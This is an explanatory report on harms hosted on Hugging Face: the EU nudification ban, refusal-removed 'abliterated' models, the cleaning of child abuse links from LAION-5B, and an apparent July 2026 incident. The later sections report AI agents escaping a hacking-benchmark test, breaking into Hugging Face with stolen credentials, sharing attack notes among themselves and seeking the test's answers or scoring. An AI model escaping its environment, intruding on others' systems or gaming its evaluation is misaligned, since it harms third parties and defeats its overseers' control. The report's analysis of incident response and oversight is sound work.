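The audit appeared just as the European Union was changing the law. The amended AI Act entered into force on 27 July 2026 and gave companies until 2 December to comply with a ban on nudification systems, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026). The European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification’ apps starts to apply* confirms that the ban took effect on that date. Nobody may now sell, offer or use such a system in the EU. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover.

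The AI Act ban covers more than tools that advertise undressing. The ban, as quoted in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026), applies to a system whose intended purpose is to make sexual images of identifiable people without their explicit consent. It also applies to a system that lacks adequate safeguards if such images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that requires no significant technical modification. A user breaks the rule only by using the system to make such images.

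AI Forensics drew no legal conclusions, but its evidence fits the second condition quite well. A six-word request is a highly foreseeable form of misuse, and the code review found almost no safeguards. A Space that passed the auditors' photograph to an unfiltered model would be difficult to defend. Some of the requests they recorded may still fall outside the ban, which applies to intimate parts and sexually explicit activities. A degrading picture of a fully dressed woman could therefore be legal under this provision.

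Responsibility is harder to assign on a hub than in an app store, because one person may release a general image model, a second may train it on sexual images, and a third may put it in a Space that Hugging Face runs. Köver (2026), in *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will* ("How the EU wants to curb sexualised deepfakes"), explains that someone who deliberately modifies an open model, for instance by removing its safeguards, becomes liable for the result as if it were a new system. This protects the original developer, as the campaign group AlgorithmWatch had urged. The group warned that liability for every conceivable misuse would cripple open research and leave the market to a few large companies.

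However, the modification may come from an anonymous account, and the quoted provisions do not say when a hub is responsible for what it hosts. The Commission is consulting on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027. It has also demanded information from Google Play, the Apple App Store, Google Search and Meta about how they keep nudification apps off their services. The Commission did not name Hugging Face among the recipients.

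In *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They linked 46 of the women, about one in six, to deepfake pornography, although only eight had manipulated images of themselves online at the time. The rest mostly appeared in search records or on pages that offered a nudification tool beside their portrait. Shultz and colleagues want enforcement to cover the misuse of open-weight models and hosting companies to be required to check what they host.

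Early enforcement of the EU's ban on AI nudification has been limited. Nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still available in the EU on 3 December, a day after the ban took effect, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). That is too soon to judge the law, but national authorities will do much of the enforcement, and their resources are modest. Köver reports that Germany's regulator received just over 40 new staff positions for all its duties under the AI Act.

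In July 2025, Transformer reported that neither Britain nor the United States had explicitly banned distributing tools for making sexual deepfakes. By October 2026, Britain's Home Office had published *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026), which advises police on new offences of making or supplying these generators. An uploader in Britain may therefore risk prosecution as well as the loss of an account.

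### Uncensored models and one removal

Uncensored language models divide opinion much more than Spaces that digitally undress strangers, which almost nobody defends. Hugging Face's rules are also harder to apply to these models. In July 2026 the hub held more than 6,500 models with labels such as "abliterated", "uncensored" or "heretic", according to Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*. That was about 0.2% of its models at the time.

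It has become easy to make a model that rarely refuses harmful requests. In 2024, Andrew Arditi and his colleagues discovered that a small part of a language model's internals largely determines whether it refuses a request. If someone finds and removes that part, the model answers most of the requests it used to refuse and keeps most of its other abilities. A free program called Heretic now automates this process.

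The content policy prohibits models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. It does not clearly prohibit a model just because its refusals have been removed. In early October Hugging Face removed an altered version of GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model. The uploader, Audnai, had included "abliterated for offensive cyber" in the model's name.

Another abliterated GLM-5.3 from Audnai was still on the hub in November, without the last three words. Users had to accept conditions before they could download it. In Audnai's own tests, it refused only 7.5% of harmful requests. Models that other uploaders promoted for attacks also stayed up. One uploader said its version of GLM-5.3 was built for offensive cybersecurity and had produced working ransomware and keyloggers. Hugging Face did not answer when Stokel-Walker asked why it had removed one model and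 left the others.

The name may have been the reason. If so, the rule is easy to evade, since an uploader can delete a few words from the name and publish the same weights again. But a model with an equally explicit description stayed up, which suggests that Hugging Face was not applying even this rule consistently. It may have acted on the one model that somebody reported.

### The case for removal and the case for hosting

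Supporters of removal worry mainly about how capable open-weight models have become. In September 2026, Anthropic found that GLM-5.3 wrote a working attack on known web browser weaknesses in 12% of attempts. In separate tests, a version without its safety restrictions complied with every harmful request. George Kurtz, head of the security company CrowdStrike, told Stokel-Walker that abliterated models were "certainly problematic". He has a commercial interest because his company sells protection against such attacks, but Anthropic's measurements support his concern.

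A skilled criminal could remove the safeguards without help from Hugging Face. Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, accepts this but sees a difference between one person altering a model and a large public site distributing the altered version to everyone. Most people who might misuse a model will not learn how to modify it first.

Kamachee and colleagues similarly argue that it is not too late to act against sexual deepfakes once a harmful model is public. They draw a comparison with online piracy, where determined people can still find pirated films, but one study they cite concluded that removing links from search results raised legal sales by 11–14%. They expect inconvenience to matter even more for non-consensual intimate imagery because many perpetrators are teenagers. The comparison is plausible for casual abuse with a free Space but weaker for cyberattacks,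 where a single capable group willing to search for a model can do a great deal of damage.

They also recommend that developers leave sexual images out of the training data, which makes a model harder to misuse. Stability AI did this with Stable Diffusion 2. On Civitai, Kamachee and colleagues found 37,075 sexual variants of the first generation of Stable Diffusion and only 186 of the second. Much of that gap exists because people made fewer variants of the second generation overall, but the sexual share also fell, from about a third of all variants to a sixth. Forum users wrote that they had abandoned the newer model because it could not produce sexual content, and the older one was still available to them.

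One argument for hosting these models is that they have legitimate users. A security tester may need a working attack to prove that a client's system is vulnerable, and ordinary models often refuse to write one. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who developed Heretic, a tool that removes safety training, calls that training "censorship" and says the resulting model is only "an answering machine". On this view, the person who asks the question is responsible for what happens next.

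Removal might also achieve little. Heretic would still be available, and anyone with the original weights could repeat the process. Uploaders whose models Hugging Face deleted could move to a smaller site, as the Civitai users did, and take their audience with them. Hugging Face at least scans for malware, though its scanners missed the trojan in the uncensored models that Malspark found. Researchers can also study uncensored models more easily on a public hub. A ban that relied on labels would mostly catch uploaders who labeled their models honestly.

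Arditi, whose research helped make these models possible, told Stokel-Walker that he felt "a bit torn". Neither side has measured whether fewer people commit crimes with uncensored models when a large hub refuses to host them, though that would matter most.

A rule like GitHub's would settle some of the easier cases. Hugging Face could remove models that their uploaders promote for attacks on other people's systems, regardless of title, and keep general uncensored models online but gated. That would have covered the GLM-5.3 version whose maker boasted of ransomware. It would not stop someone from downloading a model that isn't promoted for attacks and using it for the same purpose. For image models of real people, the hub could be stricter and ask the uploader for proof of consent, since the person shown can give or refuse it.

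## Removing child abuse images from an open training dataset

Hugging Face's problems with image editors and uncensored models remain largely unresolved, but an earlier problem with a dataset was fixed. In December 2023, a researcher at Stanford University reported that LAION-5B, an open dataset for training image generators, contained links to child sexual abuse material. LAION, the non-profit that made the dataset, withdrew it immediately and released a cleaned version eight months later, with help from child-safety organisations in Britain and Canada.

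### A dataset made of links

Christoph Schuhmann, a German high school teacher, founded LAION in 2021 to create open datasets and models, according to *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (2026). LAION built LAION-5B from Common Crawl, a huge public archive of web pages. LAION's software collected each image's address and alt text, which website owners write for people who can't see the image. It then discarded pairs whose text and image clearly didn't match.

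About 5.85 billion entries remained in LAION-5B. Each had a link to a picture, a caption and automatic estimates, such as how likely the picture was to be sexual. The dataset did not contain the pictures themselves, so anyone training a model had to download them from the original websites. The image generator Stable Diffusion was trained on parts of LAION-5B, and people still adapt its early versions to make sexual content.

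LAION had tried to filter out illegal images before releasing the dataset, using keywords and an image-recognition model. David Thiel, the Stanford researcher, told Hendrix (2023), in *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*, that some of the keywords, such as "underaged", made little sense because people who post abuse images don't label them that way. He thought a child-safety organisation could have helped LAION remove every known abuse image while it was assembling the dataset.

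### Finding images without looking at them

Thiel was chief technologist at the Stanford Internet Observatory, which studies the misuse of technology. US law did not allow him to open the suspected pictures to check them, so he relied mainly on hashes. A hash is the kind of digital fingerprint used in model signing, and two people can compare hashes to find out whether they have the same picture without showing it to each other.

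A cryptographic hash changes completely if a single pixel changes, while a perceptual hash stays nearly the same when someone resizes or compresses the picture. Child-safety organisations keep lists of both kinds of hash for abuse images their analysts have identified.

In *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, Thiel (2023) combined hash matching with two other techniques. He started with the entries that LAION's software had rated most likely to be sexual and sent their links to PhotoDNA, Microsoft's perceptual hashing service, which fetched each picture and compared it with known abuse images. Thiel passed the matches to the Canadian Centre for Child Protection (C3P), whose staff may legally view such material, and they removed the false positives.

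Thiel then used the confirmed entries to search for pictures with similar subjects, which produced hundreds of thousands of new candidates for PhotoDNA to check. A classifier from the child-safety group Thorn flagged possible abuse images that were not yet on any list, and C3P checked the highest-scoring ones. Finally, Thiel compared the cryptographic hashes in the dataset with a list from NCMEC, the American clearing house for reports of abuse images.

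The search found 3,226 suspected instances, and outside organisations confirmed 1,008 of them, according to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed* (2023). The true number was probably higher. About 30% of the links Thiel checked were already dead, and he told Hendrix his "gut feeling" was that the total was two to five times what he had found.

Even so, abuse images made up a tiny share of the dataset, and their effect on the models is uncertain. Thiel's report acknowledges that a model can combine what it learns from adult pornography and from ordinary pictures of children. It adds that the abuse images probably still had some influence, and that repeated copies of a picture could reinforce a particular victim's likeness.

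### Earlier warnings

People had suspected a problem for at least two years. *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation* (2023) cites a 2021 paper by Abeba Birhane, Vinay Prabhu and Emmanuel Kahembwe as one of the first to document pornography in images that LAION linked to. Also in 2021, LAION's lead engineer, Richard Vencu, wrote in a public chat that the team had tried to remove illegal images but that there was "no guarantee all of them are out".

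In August 2022 someone reported a LAION-5B entry on Hugging Face because its caption seemed to refer to paedophilia. One of the dataset's engineers replied seven months later that the link was dead and that he had removed the entry anyway. Alex Champandard, an AI researcher, later found another suspicious caption and complained publicly. Hugging Face's chief ethics scientist, Margaret Mitchell, responded that people had spent a lot of time looking for such material and that "none has been found".

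Champandard's tip led Thiel to begin his study in September 2023. None of the links in the first sample matched a known abuse image, so the tip was weak evidence by itself, though Champandard was right to suspect the dataset. Reports of individual captions gave LAION a reason to delete individual entries. Measuring how widespread the problem was required hash lists and people who could legally confirm a match, and ordinary users of the dataset had access to neither.

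The disclosure caused a dispute. LAION (2024) complains in its account of the repair that it learned of the study from Bloomberg only a day before publication, although Stanford had known about the problem for weeks or months. Gizmodo reports that LAION acted after receiving an embargoed copy of the study. Both accounts could be true if a journalist supplied the copy.

The Stanford Internet Observatory reported the image addresses to NCMEC and C3P, according to its *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*. Those organisations could get the pictures taken off the original websites, but only LAION could withdraw its dataset. It did so on the day it heard about the study, so an earlier private warning would probably have stopped new downloads sooner.

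### How LAION cleaned the dataset

LAION withdrew LAION-5B and an older dataset on 19 December 2023. According to LAION (2023), Hamburg's data protection commissioner advised that European privacy law required immediate deletion of the abuse data. LAION already had a partnership with the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British organisation that finds abuse images and gets them removed, and it formed a new one with C3P.

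Deleting the links safely was difficult because old copies of LAION-5B were in circulation, and anyone could have compared one with a cleaned version to obtain a list of links to abuse images. Thiel had come to believe that public sites should remove the datasets altogether.

LAION happened to have a cryptographic hash of every picture, which it had computed in early 2023 to detect whether someone had replaced the pictures behind the links. It could now compare these hashes with the lists from its partners without opening any links.

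| Source of the list | Date in 2024 | Hashes supplied | Entries matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| IWF | 22 February and 26 March | 2.2 million | 18 |
| C3P | 20 March | 14 million | 1,129 |
| Thiel | 24 April | 3,114 | 1,714 |
| Total without duplicates | – | 16.2 million | 2,236 |

Thiel's short list matched more entries than the other two together. At least 1,089 of the 2,236 entries, or nearly half, were on his list alone, probably because LAION could only look for exact copies, and websites often resize or compress pictures. Thiel had found many of the images on his list by perceptual matching within the dataset itself. LAION recommends that other dataset makers get hash lists from expert organisations, but those who use only exact hashes could miss a large share of the known images.

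LAION calls 2,236 an upper bound because many of the links were probably dead. The bound applies only to images that its partners' lists could identify. It reveals little about altered copies or pictures that no analyst had seen, so it doesn't refute Thiel's higher guess. The lists date from July 2024 at the latest, and LAION would need to repeat the matching as they grow.

To conceal which links led to abuse images, LAION removed about 65 million entries, nearly all for other reasons, such as a high score for sexual content combined with a suspicious caption. Someone who compares the old and new versions therefore finds roughly 29,000 removed entries for every one that matched a hash list. People with an old copy can clean it by deleting every entry that is missing from the new version. A stricter version leaves out about 176 million entries.

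LAION released both versions on 30 August 2024 under the name Re-LAION-5B. Users have to state their affiliation and accept conditions on Hugging Face before downloading either version.

### Old copies and trained models

LAION finished the repair a little over eight months after the withdrawal and two years after the 2022 report on Hugging Face. It urged everyone with an old copy to delete or clean it, but could not check whether they did. Some researchers have moved to the new version. For example, *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models (Re-LAION-Caption 19M)* (2025) describes a dataset built from it.

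Cleaning a dataset doesn't change the models already trained on it. Thiel considered the models the greater source of harm and wanted websites to stop distributing those based on Stable Diffusion 1.5 unless they had safeguards. Eight months after his report, Stable Diffusion 1.5 was still the most popular image generator on Hugging Face, with more than 6 million downloads in a month, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024).

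Runway, which had released the model, removed it from the hub on 29 August 2024, one day before the cleaned dataset appeared. Researchers had recently asked Runway and Hugging Face why it was still available. ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* reports that Runway described the removal as a "planned deprecation" of old research models. Hugging Face said it had not taken the model down.

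The model remained on Civitai, along with hundreds of derivatives. Four months earlier, Civitai had signed child-safety principles organised by Thorn, which call for limits on distributing models used to make abuse material. A Civitai spokesperson told IEEE Spectrum that the company did not know what data the model was trained on and would remove it only if there was evidence of misuse.

Copies also returned to Hugging Face. In one repository, *Stable Diffusion v1.5*, Comfy-Org offers what it calls the "exact original hash-identical model" for purposes such as testing old software. Hugging Face could easily have recognised that file by its hash. But Runway had not given safety as its reason for removing the original, and Hugging Face had never announced a ban on the model, so it had no decision to enforce with a hash check.

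### Hash matching after LAION

In 2025 the Canadian Centre for Child Protection (C3P) used image matching and manual review to check NudeNet, a collection of more than 700,000 pictures for training software to detect nudity. It found nearly 680 pictures of minors that it knew or suspected to be abusive or otherwise harmful, according to its *Child sexual abuse and exploitation images identified in dataset*. More than 120 of them showed identified or known victims. The nearly 680 images are about one in every 1,000 in NudeNet, compared with one matched link in every 2.6 million entries of LAION-5B, though the two searches did not count exactly the same things.

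NudeNet had been available on the website Academic Torrents since June 2019. C3P sent the site a removal notice, and the images it had identified are no longer available there. C3P also found more than 250 academic works that cited or used the dataset or a classifier trained on it. Of 50 works sampled, 13 had used the dataset and 29 the classifier. Unlike LAION-5B, NudeNet contained the pictures themselves, so researchers who downloaded it may have possessed abuse images without knowing.

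Large companies now use hash matching on their private training data. The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation, reports that Google, OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic search their data for abuse images. Thorn told Bloomberg that many more companies had asked it over the previous year for help cleaning datasets.

Amazon's use of the method shows what can go wrong. NCMEC received more than a million AI-related reports in 2025, up from 67,000 in 2024, and most came from Amazon's scans of training data. Amazon removed the pictures before training its models, but NCMEC called its reports "inactionable" because they gave almost no information about where the pictures came from. Amazon said it didn't have that information. It had also set a loose threshold for matches, which produced many false alarms. Amazon loses one training picture with each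 false alarm, but NCMEC has to process the report.

The reporting form made matters worse because it had a single "Generative AI" box, which companies ticked both for AI-generated abuse images and for real ones found in training data. Pfefferkorn explains in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* that for six months, journalists and politicians mistook Amazon's 380,000 reports from the first half of 2025 for a surge in AI-generated images, when none of the reports concerned such images. In the LAION case, every match came with a link, so C3P could look at the image and try to get it removed.

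Outsiders can't repeat Thiel's audit on these companies' data. He could examine LAION-5B only because LAION had published it, and *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* notes that developers have since become cautious about disclosing their training data. This makes it difficult to tell how much today's image generators still depend on LAION's datasets.

### Harms without a hash list

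Several conditions made it possible to repair LAION-5B. Nobody involved disputed that the images were illegal and harmful, so the partners didn't have to agree on a definition. Analysts had spent years building the hash lists. LAION also controlled the official version of the dataset and wanted to restore it.

Sexual images of adults published without their consent are harder to identify than child abuse images. Thiel found many sexual images in LAION-5B that looked like private photographs, but a picture rarely shows whether the person in it agreed to publication, and the law varies between countries. A hash list can help only after someone, usually the victim, has identified the image.

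Whether other private information is removed depends even more on who complains. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025) reports that when one person found their medical records through LAION-5B, a member of the LAION team replied that the website hosting the pictures was responsible. Yet in 2024 LAION removed 399 links that Human Rights Watch had reported as possibly revealing private information about children, although LAION could confirm only some of them and none were illegal. LAION's attitude may have changed after the Stanford report, or a well-known organisation with a prepared list may be harder to turn away. Biased or hateful captions are even harder to deal with, because the damage often comes from a pattern across millions of entries.

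Hash lists are also less useful against new abuse images made with AI, because an analyst has to see each image before its hash can go on a list. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) reports that the IWF found 6,310 AI-generated abuse images in the first half of 2026, compared with 4,512 in all of 2025.

Thiel suggested a more drastic approach, such as leaving all pictures of children or all sexual pictures out of training data, so that a model cannot learn to combine the two. *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (2025) tested software for finding pictures of children. The best method found 93.9% of them on the dataset where it performed best. At that rate, it would still miss millions of pictures of children in a collection the size of LAION's English-language part.

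## The joint response to the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face

Hugging Face had to act within days when AI agents broke into its servers in July 2026, whereas LAION and its partners had taken eight months to repair a dataset. The agents turned out to be OpenAI's and had escaped from a test of their hacking skills. The two companies worked out together what had happened. By early August, a large group of technology companies had formed an alliance and drafted rules for sharing information about such incidents.

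### The intrusion

OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model, which it never meant to release, on ExploitGym. This benchmark measures how well a model can find and exploit software weaknesses. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally block cyberattacks. It ran the models in an environment that was supposed to have no direct internet access. The models got out, inferred that Hugging Face might store answers to the test, and broke in to look for them, in what OpenAI (2026) called "an unprecedented cyber incident".

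According to OpenAI's technical report, published in August, between 11 and 13 July the agents ran code on 41 of the Hugging Face server processes that handle datasets. They also obtained passwords and keys for other internal systems and copied four private code repositories. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face said it had found no evidence that the agents had changed any public models, datasets or Spaces.

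The agents got in by uploading a malicious dataset. It attacked the hub itself, whose servers process uploads automatically, whereas most malware on the hub attacks people who download it. Zhao and colleagues had found malicious dataset-loading scripts on Hugging Face in 2024, so the risk was not entirely new.

### How two investigations became one

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 26 May | In an unrelated training run, OpenAI's agents use leaked Hugging Face access tokens. Around this time, an OpenAI team notices agents reaching the internet without permission. |
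| 27 June | A security alert leads OpenAI staff to an ExploitGym test. They let it continue. |
| 5–7 July | OpenAI finds that agents have taken over an internal server. It rebuilds the server and resumes testing. |
| 11–13 July | The agents break into Hugging Face. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion without knowing who was behind it. |
| 17 July | OpenAI asks Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the intruder reached any OpenAI data. |
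| 19 July | Another alert leads OpenAI to start shutting down ExploitGym. |
| 20 July | The companies compare evidence and find that they are probably investigating the same incident. |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible. |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the research model. |
| 29 July | OpenAI names its outside reviewers. |
| August | OpenAI publishes its technical report. |

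Before announcing the intrusion, Hugging Face fixed the vulnerability, rebuilt the affected servers and replaced the stolen credentials it knew about. It reported the intrusion to law enforcement and advised users to replace their access tokens. Publishing early made sense because an embargo would have protected nobody. If Hugging Face had waited to learn who the attacker was, users would have received the advice about tokens five days later.

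OpenAI and Hugging Face made the breakthrough on 20 July by comparing private evidence. OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an account on another company's service, and contacted Hugging Face. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials during its own response, and had also found the same storage account and the name of an OpenAI server.

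The companies might have made the connection sooner if they had compared such details on 17 July. But OpenAI was asking as a possible victim at the time, and Hugging Face had no obvious reason to share its evidence with one of its many customers.

OpenAI had better opportunities to prevent the intrusion. The agents had been leaving notes for one another on an internal server, sharing passwords and methods of attack. The staff who handled the June alert knew about these notes, but OpenAI acknowledges that the leaders responsible for incident response did not grasp their significance in early July. It also concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Sharing information between companies would not have helped at that stage, because OpenAI had not yet understood the importance of the information it held.

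Coordinated vulnerability disclosure worked normally, but too slowly to contain the agents. The internal server ran Artifactory, JFrog's program for storing software packages. OpenAI reported one weakness in it to JFrog on 6 July and resumed testing the next day. By 8 July the agents had reached the internet again, and they went on to exploit a different weakness in Artifactory. OpenAI and JFrog later reproduced the problems and checked the patches together.

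The agents had also used leaked credentials for accounts on other services. In its 28 July update, OpenAI reported four such accounts connected with the Hugging Face attack and promised to keep notifying the services' owners directly.

### Outside reviewers

Three outside organisations examined the incident for OpenAI, with different degrees of independence. OpenAI retained CrowdStrike, a security company, to assist its lawyers, and CrowdStrike helped OpenAI check its account of what the agents had done on each network. METR and Redwood Research, which study the risks of advanced AI, assessed the models' behaviour and agreed with OpenAI that they would publish their own findings and the terms of their work.

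The separate review was useful because it explained the agents' motives differently. OpenAI concluded that they had tried to cheat by finding solutions to the test. METR, in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026), found that they seemed mainly to want to learn how OpenAI scored the test. It also found that about 1,200 agents had communicated with one another and about 700 had joined the attack. If METR is right about the motive, hiding the answers more carefully would not remove it.

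OpenAI plans to define which kinds of model behaviour staff must escalate, which teams must respond and who can stop a test. It is also building a way to end a test automatically if the staff on call do not answer an alert. OpenAI believes its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face. That is encouraging, but an attack is easier to recognise after studying it, so a new attack would be a better test of the system.

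### Why Hugging Face used an open-weight model

Hugging Face had a log of more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions and wanted to use AI to help analyse it. Its staff first tried leading commercial models over the internet, but the analysis required submitting the attacker's commands and pieces of malicious code, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests. Hugging Face says the safeguards could not distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone carrying one out.

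Hugging Face staff then ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on the company's own machines and used it to reconstruct the timeline, list the stolen credentials and separate real damage from decoys. The company estimates that this took hours instead of days.

Hugging Face recommends that, before an emergency, defenders choose and test a capable model they can run themselves, because a hosted model may refuse to help. It adds that running the model locally keeps the attacker's data, and any passwords in it, from leaving the organisation. This would be a benefit even if no hosted model refused.

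OpenAI has since admitted Hugging Face to a programme that gives vetted defenders broader access to its models for security work. This should reduce refusals, but the organisation still has to obtain approval in advance and send sensitive logs to another company. Running a large model locally takes considerable computing power, and one reader asked below the disclosure whether organisations with little of it could manage. Another replied that GLM-5.2 would run on four "sparks", apparently meaning small Nvidia computers.

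The case supports hosting capable open-weight models, but it isn't evidence for hosting uncensored ones. Hugging Face names the version released by GLM's developer, not one of the altered copies that provoked the dispute over removal. It also stresses that its experience is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models.

NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance* uses the incident to argue that defenders need advanced open models and that keeping weights secret does not remove the danger. The intrusion supports the second point, since the models that attacked Hugging Face were closed. But OpenAI could lock away the research model's weights within days, which is impossible once the public has downloaded a model.

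### The Open Secure AI Alliance

NVIDIA launched the Open Secure AI Alliance on 27 July, eleven days after Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion. The launch was also a response to other events. The Stack (2026) connects it with Moonshot AI's release of Kimi-K3, a Chinese open-weight model nearly as capable as the best closed ones.

The first list of partners had 36 names besides NVIDIA, according to noze's *Open Secure AI Alliance*, an Italian commentary on the launch. By 4 August the alliance had more than 120 members, including Hugging Face, Microsoft, Amazon, GitHub and Mistral, as well as JFrog and Palo Alto Networks, which both contribute to the defences against malicious models. OpenAI and Anthropic did not join. The Stack reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was worried about open-weight models being used as weapons and called for mandatory safety testing of all AI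 models.

The members want to develop open tools for finding and fixing weaknesses, controlling what agents may do and recording their actions. The Linux Foundation's *Open Models and Open Weights Are Foundational to Secure AI* stresses the software around a model, which determines what an agent can see and do. Making that software open lets outsiders test it. This approach suits the July intrusion well because the agents succeeded partly through shared passwords and weak barriers between systems.

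The alliance also has a political aim. NVIDIA asks governments to treat open models as "defensive assets, not liabilities" and opposes blanket restrictions on them. A company could share the alliance's technical goals and still disagree with this position, which may help explain why some companies did not join.

NVIDIA says the alliance's work on vulnerabilities builds on Akrites, which the Linux Foundation set up in June, and on the foundation's existing open-source security projects. All of them aim to get weaknesses fixed and disclosed, but the launch announcement does not explain how they will divide the work. A researcher who finds a weakness in a model-loading library could therefore have another place to report it, in addition to the channels that FLARE-AI was meant to connect.

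### What members would share under SAFE

The alliance's most relevant project for joint incident response is the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, NVIDIA, Red Hat and other members drafted the proposal, and the Linux Foundation opened it for public comment on 4 August. The foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) describes a confidential exchange in which companies would learn from one another's incidents and near misses without focusing on blame.

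Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) gives the main terms of the draft. Members would have to report an AI system that:

- enters or exploits another organisation's system without permission
- breaches confidential information
- keeps probing a live system after its operator suspects that it has no permission.

A member could not avoid the duty by explaining that the agent had believed it was in a simulation. Members would also report some near misses and keep records of prompts, the agent's actions, and the permissions and passwords it used.

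| Deadline in the draft | What a member must do |
|---|---|
| As soon as possible | Notify affected organisations |
| 72 hours | Notify customers of a credible data exposure |
| Four business days | Send a first confidential report to SAFE |
| 30 days | Publish preliminary findings, where security and the law allow |
| 90 days | Report on progress with repairs |

SAFE would look for failures that recur across companies, then recommend protections against them. It might also publish tests and rules for detecting attacks, which organisations could use without knowing which company had suffered the incident. Governments could observe the exchange but would not control it.

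The drafters modelled SAFE on NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which collects confidential reports about flight safety. Justin Boitano of NVIDIA told Axios that the software around an agent could work like a flight recorder. NASA's system is voluntary, whereas companies that join SAFE would accept duties and deadlines. They would get confidentiality in return, but Axios found no formal safe harbour for a company whose report contained damaging facts.

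SAFE was still a proposal when the alliance moved to the Linux Foundation on 2 September, according to Virtualization & Cloud Review's *NVIDIA-Founded Open Secure AI Alliance Moves to Linux Foundation* (2026). In August, Cybersecurity Dive questioned how widely companies would adopt SAFE without OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models had both recently escaped from tests and attacked other companies. Their absence is a serious gap because SAFE is a scheme for learning from incidents with advanced agents, and they are among the companies most likely to have such incidents.

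### Would SAFE have changed the July response?

In late July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on the day it found the connection and informed the public a day later. This was faster than the SAFE draft would require, which would have allowed four business days for a confidential report.

SAFE might have helped more in the preceding week. Hugging Face could have given it the server name and storage account from its investigation. If OpenAI had been a member, SAFE might have passed those details to it before OpenAI's own alert on 19 July. By then the agents had left Hugging Face's systems, so a faster match would have shortened the investigation and helped other affected companies, but it would not have prevented the theft.

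Preventing the intrusion would have required a report about the earlier events. The unauthorised use of Hugging Face tokens on 26 May seems to meet the draft's definition of an incident. A report within four business days would have arrived by 1 June, about six weeks before the intrusion. But OpenAI's account of that episode draws on its later investigation, and the team that noticed the forbidden internet access may not have known about the tokens. A company can meet a SAFE reporting deadline only if it recognises that it has had an incident. The takeover of OpenAI's own server, which began on 26 June and which OpenAI discovered on 5 July, could have counted as a near miss.

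### Neutral control and commercial interests

In its launch announcement, NVIDIA listed partners and software but set out no charter, governing board or obligations for members. It was therefore reasonable to object that one company had too much control over a supposedly shared project. The move to the Linux Foundation partly answers that objection, because the alliance's new host does not sell AI chips. The draft for SAFE also recommends independent governance, with no single vendor in control of its findings. It matters a great deal who would choose the governors, because members might have to investigate one another.

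NVIDIA has a clear commercial interest in the alliance's success. Fortune (2026) points out that people who download open models need computers to run them, and those computers usually contain NVIDIA's chips. A strong supply of open models also gives customers an alternative to the closed laboratories, several of which are developing their own chips.

Other members also have products to promote. NVIDIA's *AI Leaders Propose SAFE Guidelines for Cybersecurity Transparency* lists among the contributions a CrowdStrike model that writes queries for CrowdStrike's own security software, and a Cisco tool that runs on an NVIDIA program. At the launch, NVIDIA also listed safetensors, which Hugging Face had transferred to the PyTorch Foundation in April. The number of contributions listed is therefore not a good measure of what the alliance has added.

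The software can be useful despite the commercial motives behind it. Many of the contributions are open source, so a competitor can inspect and use them without buying the rest of the product. Microsoft, for example, has released tools that turn findings from past incidents into repeatable tests. The companies outside the alliance have commercial interests too. Stricter rules for open-weight models could help Anthropic compete, though Amodei's safety concerns may be sincere and correct. SAFE's recommendations would be easier to trust if people without a commercial interest could examine the evidence behind them.

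### No place for ethical harms

The alliance's published list of partners contains no specialist rights group or child-safety organisation. Most of the partners are companies, although the list includes Mozilla and EleutherAI, which have interests beyond selling security products. SAFE's proposed members are developers and users of AI, security researchers, operators of critical infrastructure, government and standards bodies, and suppliers such as cloud and hosting companies. Virtualization & Cloud Review mentions no category for ethicists or people harmed by AI. Anyone can comment on the draft, but commenters get no vote on what members must report.

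The scope is just as narrow. A Space that undresses people in photographs would normally fall outside SAFE's reporting duty, because it does not need to enter anyone's computer or breach confidential information. A biased hiring model would also fall outside it. An agent that leaked medical records would probably qualify, because that privacy harm is also a breach of confidential information. AI Forensics published its audit of image editors on Hugging Face the day after the alliance launched, but the draft for SAFE a week later addressed different problems.

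Mistral, one of the members, released a safety classifier that might still help with those problems. Anyone can download it, and it can process more than text. The maker of a Space could use such a model to check images or requests, depending on what it detects. The two fields would then share a tool, but this would not give ethicists a role in deciding how a hub responds.

SAFE could reasonably stay narrow, because security companies already know how to investigate unauthorised access and adding disputes about bias could delay a scheme that has not yet started. But Hugging Face, which helped to draft SAFE, faces both security and ethical harms on its site. It could share security incidents through SAFE and create a separate exchange with child-safety and rights groups, with a common contact point for cases that involve both kinds of harm.

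### Disclosure without a clear legal duty

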